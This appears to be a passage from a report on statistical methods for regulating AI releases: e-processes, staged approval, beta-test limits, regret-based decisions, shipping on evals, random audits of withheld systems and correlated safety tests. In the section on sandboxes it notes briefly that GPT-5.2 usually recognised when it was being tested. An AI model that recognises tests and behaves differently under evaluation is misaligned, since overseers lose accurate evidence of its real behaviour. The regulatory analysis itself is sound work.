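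For example, suppose a test result Z follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and, for bad products, a mean of 0. One valid e-value is exp(Z - 1/2). A result of 3 gives an e-value of 12.2 and a cap of $122 million, while a result of 0 gives a cap of $6 million. E-values from independent observations can be multiplied, so in a larger trial a good product's cap can soon exceed its whole market. But the regulator needs the power to cap profits, which the FDA does not have. An AI regulator might limit the number of users instead, but profit per user would be hard to predict.

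Tests that continue as data arrive create another problem, because the developer can wait for a lucky result. If it pays $10 million once and gets three independent attempts at the 5% test, a bad product will pass 14% of the time. With a reward of $150 million, that chance is worth $21 million, which is more than the developer paid, so the rule no longer deters developers who know their product is bad.

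In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) solve this with an *e-process*, a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad product, no matter when the developer chooses to stop. They prove that if the developer receives its reward only at the end, a rule deters bad applicants under every stopping strategy exactly when it is based on an e-process.

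The regulator can also grant rewards in stages. A bad product's score has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching any given level a. The regulator could therefore allow $60 million of profit from a limited release when the score reaches 20, and another $1.4 billion from a general release when it reaches 200. A bad applicant could expect at most $60 million/20 + $1,400 million/200 = $10 million, which only covers its entry cost. The developer keeps what it has earned even if later evidence is unfavourable.

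In Chugg and colleagues' version, the developer pays only once, at the start. Bates and colleagues have a version with a separate payment for each round, but the maximum number of rounds has to be fixed in advance.

### Limited testing before full release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule for AI. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm to others is low enough. Otherwise, it permits only a beta test (a trial release) and caps the number of users. In the second stage, it decides from the test results whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

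Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to that harm. In this model, a tax on realised harm works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but it fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million, and the regulator expects it to cause $150 million of harm while the developer expects $50 million. The developer then expects to pay only $50 million in tax and goes ahead.

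A tax on the harm that the regulator expects, $150 million, would stop this release. But it does not lead developers to choose the right size of beta test, because optimists overestimate the chance that a test will lead to a profitable full release. In the model, the best number of test users is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 - α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number needed to be sure of learning about the risk. N is the whole population, α describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the size of the test, and Λ is the benefit of learning relative to the cost of exposing one more user. With N at 100 million, κ at 1 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. A developer whose optimism doubles Λ would want the full million.

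The regulator could correct for this with a tax based on each developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate per user would still lead developers with different beliefs to run tests of different sizes. A direct limit on the number of users avoids the problem because the regulator does not need to know what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could achieve the same result if it jumped whenever a developer departed from the right test size, but such a tax is effectively a limit.

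The model treats developers' beliefs as fixed optimism, so the regulator loses nothing by ignoring them. This poorly describes a developer with real private information. In the running example, all 1,000 candidates look identical to the regulator and would face the same limit, although the half the developer prefers has a 2% incident rate and the other half has an 18% rate. If the developer submitted systems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the beta tests would at least produce outcomes for them.

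Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a withdrawn system does no further harm. A developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it, and a single test user could do serious damage with a model that is good at hacking. Small tests also miss rare harms. If one user in a million would suffer a particular harm, a test with 250,000 users has only about a 22% chance of including a case.

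### Hidden rewards, gamed tests and unpayable penalties

Hossain and colleagues assume that the regulator knows how much approval is worth to the applicant. For an AI developer, approval may be worth far more than the product's profits if it attracts investors or keeps a rival from taking the market. Suppose a test costs $10 million, and the regulator estimates the reward for approval at $150 million and sets a false-pass rate of 6%. Under that estimate, a bad applicant can expect only $9 million from taking the test, which is less than it costs. If the true reward is $1.5 billion, the same applicant can expect $90 million.

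AI developers may also earn large rewards from bad products more easily than drug companies can. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because the market and later monitoring would expose it. A dangerous AI system can work very well for its customers while harming other people, so the harm may not reduce its sales.

The false-pass rate may be wrong if developers can game the test by training on similar questions, reporting selectively or submitting a different version from the one they release. If gaming raised the rate from 5% to 30%, a bad applicant's expected reward would rise from $7.5 million to $45 million at the lower stakes, well above the cost of the test. The regulator should therefore calculate deterrence using the pass rate of bad products whose developers are trying to pass. It could estimate this rate by paying a team to try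 to get a deliberately flawed system through the test.

Penalties can make up for a weak test only if developers can pay them. If the reward is $1 billion and the false-pass rate is 5%, the expected penalty after a wrongful approval would have to exceed $800 million to deter a bad applicant. If the regulator caught only half of wrongful approvals, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion. A start-up with $500 million could not pay that, so the amount above $500 million would do little to deter it.

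Guerreiro and colleagues model this limit by assuming that taxes cannot exceed sales revenue. Taxes on realised harm then fail even when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Taxes on expected harm still lead to the right final decision but generally make beta tests too large. The two-stage rule still works because it does not depend on collecting money after the harm occurs.

Deterrence offers little protection against the largest harms. If one wrongful approval could cost $1 trillion, even a false-pass rate of 0.1% would mean an average loss of $1 billion per dangerous system submitted. A developer that believes its system is safe will submit it whatever the penalty, so the regulator has to rely on an accurate test and limits on early exposure.

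## Making the release decision and keeping it checkable

Even a good estimate of risk doesn't settle whether to allow a release, particularly if the estimate is a range. Suppose the developer in the running example asks to release another 1,000 candidates, similar to the last 1,000. A regulator must accept or refuse the whole batch and will tolerate an incident rate of up to 5%. That limit would make sense if each release were worth $1 million to society and each incident cost $20 million, since the batch would then break even at 50 incidents. At the true rate of 10%, releasing it would lose $1 billion. But the regulator has only the old record, which shows 10 incidents in 500 releases, a rate of 2%.

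### Three ways to decide

One approach is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The regulator assigns a probability to each possible incident rate and compares the average losses from accepting and refusing. The loss here is proportional to the number of incidents, so only the mean incident rate matters. If the regulator considers all values of ρ from -0.3 to 0.3 equally likely, the mean rate is about 2% and it accepts. If it considers all values from -0.9 to 0 equally likely, the mean rate is about 9% and it refuses.

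A regulator that does not trust any prior can minimise its worst-case regret, which is the largest possible gap between the result of its decision and the best result available in hindsight. Without assumptions about the withheld systems, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. Accepting a batch with a 51% rate would lose $9.2 billion, while refusing one with a 1% rate would give up $800 million, so the regulator refuses. With a Γ of 5, the range narrows to 1.2% to 5.6%. Accepting could then lose about $130 million and refusing could give up about $760 million, so the regulator accepts.

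The strictest approach is to accept only if the top of the range is within the limit:

| Assumption about withheld systems | Possible overall rate | Smallest worst-case regret | Upper bound must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| As risky as released ones (Γ = 1) | 2% | Accept | Accept |
| Γ = 5 | 1.2% to 5.6% | Accept | Refuse |
| Γ = 11 | 1.1% to 10.2% | Refuse | Refuse |
| None | 1% to 51% | Refuse | Refuse |

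The uncorrected rate of 2% passes under every rule, although the true rate is twice the limit. Accepting at a Γ of 5 is also a mistake. Because the true Γ is about 11, it costs $1 billion instead of the expected maximum of $130 million. A regulator using worst-case regret would accept up to a Γ of about 9, whereas one using the upper bound would stop at about 4.3.

Refusing always yields zero in this example, so the upper-bound rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call this maximin, and *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that people sometimes confuse it with minimising regret. Unlike minimising regret, maximin ignores what a refusal gives up. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reports a common complaint that the worst case used in minimising regret can be implausible. Here, that worst case would require all 500 withheld systems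 to be dangerous.

A regulator can reduce its worst-case regret further by accepting part of the batch. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that the best share to accept is the maximum regret from refusing divided by the sum of the maximum regrets from refusing and accepting. With no assumptions, that share is 800 / (800 + 9,200), or 8%. Releasing 80 candidates chosen at random lowers the worst-case regret only from $800 million to $736 million, but the regulator would also learn how those 80 turned out.

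These calculations ignore sampling error. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, study a decision maker who has a noisy estimate and a known bound on how far the truth may lie from the quantity being estimated. If that bound is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the decision maker minimises worst-case regret by acting on the estimate as if the bound were zero. At a Γ of 5, the range extends 2.2 points either side of its midpoint, so the regulator could ignore it only if the standard error were at least 1.8 points. If the range is wider relative to the standard error, the best rule is to randomise unless the estimate is far from the limit for release.

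Which systems the limit applies to matters as much as the choice of rule. A limit on the average incident rate of the whole batch lets safe systems offset dangerous ones. For example, if half the candidates have a 2% incident rate and the other half have 8%, the batch still passes a 5% limit. A regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to the marginal systems instead.

### When tests alone can justify a release

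Developers would often like to make smaller decisions about updates from evaluation results, without waiting for an A/B test. In an A/B test, a company gives an update to a random share of its users and compares them with the rest. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when it is safe to skip this step.

To justify skipping the A/B test, a company needs a record of how each past update of the same kind affected both the evaluation score and real users. It can then check whether larger gains in the score went with larger gains for users. An AI judge that agrees with human raters about individual answers is not enough, nor is a benchmark that ranks different models as people would. Similarly, in medicine, a biomarker can be correlated with survival among patients without predicting whether a drug will help them live longer.

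Measurement noise can make a useful relationship look weak. In Schultzberg's main example, the true effects on the test explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, but the company sees only estimates of both. True test effects have a variance of 4 and their measurement error has a variance of 1, so true effects account for 4/5 of the variation in the test estimates. For user effects, both variances are 0.09, so the fraction is 1/2. The test estimates therefore explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the variation in the user estimates. The company can correct this share by subtracting the known error variances before calculating it.

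The corrected relationship gives a rule with three outcomes: ship the update, stop it, or send it to an A/B test. In the example, each extra point on the test predicts an extra 0.093 points for users, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction. To keep the chance of a useless or harmful update at 10% or less, the predicted gain must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 points. The thresholds are then:

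| Change in test score | Decision | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| +2.94 points or more | Ship | 14% |
| Between -3.02 and +2.94 points | A/B test | 80% |
| -3.02 points or less | Stop | 6% |

Even with a fairly strong relationship, the company can skip the experiment for only a fifth of its updates.

The rule also depends on a history of similar updates that were scored consistently. Mixing different kinds of update can create a relationship that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of updates in which the test explains none of the variation in outcomes, but appears to explain 81% of it when the groups are combined. An AI judge that treats the old and new versions differently can also reverse a result. If it is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version, a real gain of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25. Adding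 test questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Selection can also distort the record of past updates. If the company ran A/B tests only on updates that had passed an earlier check, the noise correction can subtract too much. In one case, this makes the test seem to explain all of the variation when it explains only 60%. The company can correct for this if it knows the rule used in the earlier check, which is easier than correcting for a developer's unrecorded judgement.

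Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments on news headlines. He used 183 pairs of headlines and had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After the correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. The threshold for shipping was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an experiment for every headline.

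A likely reason for this result is that people don't necessarily click on clear headlines. Measurement error was not the cause, since it would have hidden only about a third of the true share. The result shows that the rule can prevent reliance on an uninformative test, but it provides little evidence about how well AI developers' own tests predict outcomes.

Risk evaluators would also need an outcome common enough to measure in an A/B test. Bad replies might happen often enough, but catastrophic incidents would be too rare.

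### Why the evidence disappears

Once a company starts to use such a rule, it ships or stops some updates on test scores alone and no longer measures their effects on users. It therefore loses the evidence it would need to check those decisions. It still runs A/B tests on updates with middling scores, but those results can look normal while the rule fails on updates with high or low scores.

Schultzberg simulated this with a company that considers 150 updates per period. From the seventh period on, true test gains beyond 2 points made things worse for users, as might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The company had set a 10% limit on bad updates among those it shipped, but the share rose to 31%, or about 6 per period. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the change in only 1.7% of simulations.

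The remedy was to also A/B test a random 40% of the updates that the company would have shipped. These tests detected the change in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after it began. The number of bad updates shipped after the change fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

The company in this example can see the test scores on which it bases its decisions, so it can still estimate the original relationship from the remaining experiments. An outside evaluator cannot do this when the developer's information is private. If the rate among withheld systems rose from 18% to 40%, a regulator that relied on the 2% in the public record would not detect the increase.

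A strict rule can also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to correct it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a decision maker who learns about a group of similar cases only by accepting some of them. If later rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy is lenient at first, but after bad early results it can require rejecting all later cases, even if those results were bad luck. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance.

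### Working a random audit

In the audit described earlier, 9 of 50 randomly chosen withheld systems would have caused an incident, a rate of 18%. Half of all candidates are withheld, so averaging this with the 2% rate among released systems gives an estimated overall rate of 10%.

The usual normal approximation gives a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or 5.4 percentage points, for the withheld rate, so its 95% interval is roughly 7% to 29%. (The earlier interval of 9% to 31% comes from a more accurate method.) For the overall rate, the interval is roughly 5% to 15%. Fifty outcomes have narrowed the range from 50 percentage points to about 11, without requiring an instrument, a value of Γ or the assumption that hidden risk is normally distributed. Under all three decision rules, the regulator now refuses the batch.

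The audit works because the evaluator knows each system's chance of selection. Every withheld system had a 10% chance, so each incident in the sample stands for 10, and the 9 incidents stand for 90. Adding the 10 visible incidents gives 100 among 1,000 candidates. The same kind of reweighting failed earlier because hidden risk affected which systems had visible outcomes, whereas a random draw decides which withheld systems the audit samples.

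More records from released systems cannot replace the audit. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves a similar result that when a search excludes part of a collection, checking the included items cannot certify anything about what the search missed. Targeted audits like Mansouri's can narrow the bounds faster, but their samples do not represent all withheld systems.

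A small audit can justify rejecting a batch more easily than accepting one. For the overall rate to stay below 5%, the withheld rate must be below 8%. With 50 audited systems, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 7% if none causes an incident and about 11% if one does. A regulator using the upper-bound rule could therefore accept the batch only if none of the 50 systems caused an incident.

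Lenders have run audits like this. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from the German lender Kreditech, which granted 1,967 loans without first scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those Kreditech had accepted normally. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so if the sample was representative, the applicants it rejected would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it accepted.

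Guessing the missing outcomes takes fewer resources but is less useful. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues developed a way to infer whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid, and found that it had only modest potential to improve credit scores. They considered correcting the way lenders evaluate the scores much more promising.

Audits can also continue while a rule is in use. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose checking every AI decision with a confidence score below some threshold and a random share of the others. The results then move the threshold up or down. Suppose the aim is for at most 10% of errors to escape checking, and the random share is also 10%. An error in a random check raises the threshold by eight steps, because it suggests that other errors escaped checking.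 An error in a decision below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step.

This controls the share of unchecked errors even if the confidence scores are poor, but only after many errors. With a step size of 0.1, the guarantee allows a deviation of 20 divided by the number of errors, which is 40 percentage points after 50 errors and 1 point after 2,000. The method would therefore suit a developer that screens thousands of access requests better than one that reviews 1,000 candidate systems.

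### Obtaining outcomes without exposing the public

A bank can limit its losses by making small loans, but an evaluator cannot release randomly chosen AI systems that might be dangerous. The audit therefore has to use a substitute for general release, though no substitute provides everything that general release would.

Testers or other AI models can play the users in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system's working environment. Evaluators can then test even very dangerous abilities, if the isolation holds. But testers will not think of everything that millions of users would try, and the system may recognise the test, as GPT-5.2 usually did.

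Limited release provides real users, but there are fewer of them and they are often more careful. If the 50 audited systems had a fifth of the normal exposure, and incidents fell in proportion, the expected count would be about 2 instead of 9. The evaluator would then estimate the withheld rate at about 4% and the overall rate at about 3%, and the batch would seem to pass. Adjusting for exposure would correct this only if the selected customers used the systems the way everyone else does.

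Simulated deployment exposes nobody and can cover every candidate, but it has the limits described earlier, especially for rare harms and new abilities.

The evaluator can test any of these substitutes on released systems, whose incidents are known. If a sandbox reproduced 6 of the 10 known incidents and gave no false alarms, an evaluator who found 9 incidents in the audit would estimate about 15 real ones, or a withheld rate of 30%. As with any proxy outcome, this assumes the sandbox works as well on withheld systems as on released ones.

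Some systems may be too dangerous to audit. If the developer exempted 20 of its 500 withheld systems, the evaluator could treat their outcomes as unknown, which would widen the range for all 1,000 candidates by 2 percentage points. The developer should have to name these systems before the random draw, because otherwise it could exempt selected systems that it expected to do badly.

### Tests that share blind spots

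Developers often require a model to pass several tests, but similar tests may miss the same flaws, which makes the additional tests less protective. Suppose each of three tests misses 30% of dangerous systems. If the misses were independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of dangerous systems would pass all three, or about 3 of the 100 in the running example. If the underlying scores instead had a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous systems, about 10 would pass.

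Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how many tests a developer would need in a harder case, with 1,000 unacceptable models for every 10 good ones. Each test passes 30% of unacceptable models and fails 5% of good ones. The goal is for 99% of the models that pass every test to be good:

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
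| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Adding tests can eventually meet the target, but the developer would then reject most good models. If the tests were independent, the developer could avoid this by allowing some failures. Requiring at least 15 passes out of 20 would meet the 99% target and keep almost every good model, while requiring all 20 would keep only 36% of them. If the test results had a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes would not meet the target.

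An error in the assumed correlation between tests can matter more than the pass mark. In another example, a developer has 12 tests and 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are good. It releases only versions that pass all 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as assumed, it can expect to release 0.4 bad versions, but if the correlation is really 0.4, it can expect to release 4.3. These figures come from a simple statistical model in which a single hidden factor links all the tests. Pollanen does not measure the correlation in any real set of safety tests.

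Developers cannot estimate this correlation from a table of public scores, because good models tend to do well on everything. They have to measure it separately among dangerous and safe systems, so they need to know which systems are dangerous. A random audit can help by identifying some of the dangerous systems among those withheld.

Without such a model, proving that a set of tests meets a strict target takes far more data. In one of Pollanen's examples, a developer comparing 20 possible pass marks would need about 221,000 unacceptable models to certify the 99% target, even if none of them passed.

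### What an evaluator should report

A reader should be able to see which assumption a release decision depends on. For the batch of 1,000 candidates, the report could contain the following:

| Item | What to state | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The systems, the outcome, the exposure and the limit | Incidents among all 1,000 candidates in a year of general release, at most 5% |
| Candidate list | How many systems exist, what counts as one, and who checked | 500 released and 500 withheld, checked against the developer's training records |
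| Uncorrected result | The rate among released systems and the share of incidents reported | 10 of 500, or 2%, with full reporting |
| Source of the correction | The instrument, the value of Γ or the audit, and the reason to trust it | No instrument; a random audit of 50 withheld systems, with 9 incidents |
| Corrected result | The range, including sampling error | 10%, roughly 5% to 15% |
| Decision rule | The rule, chosen before seeing the result | Accept only if the upper bound is at most 5%, so refuse |
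| Reversing assumption | What would have to be true for the opposite decision to be right | The audit overstates the withheld rate by a factor of more than 2.25 |
| Future checks | The share of later decisions to audit at random, and the result that would suspend the rule | 10% of withheld systems each year; suspend the rule if their incident rate differs significantly from 18% |

The factor of 2.25 is the audited rate of 18% divided by 8%, the rate at which the batch would just meet the limit. Without the audit, the evaluator would instead report the breakdown value of Γ, about 4.3.
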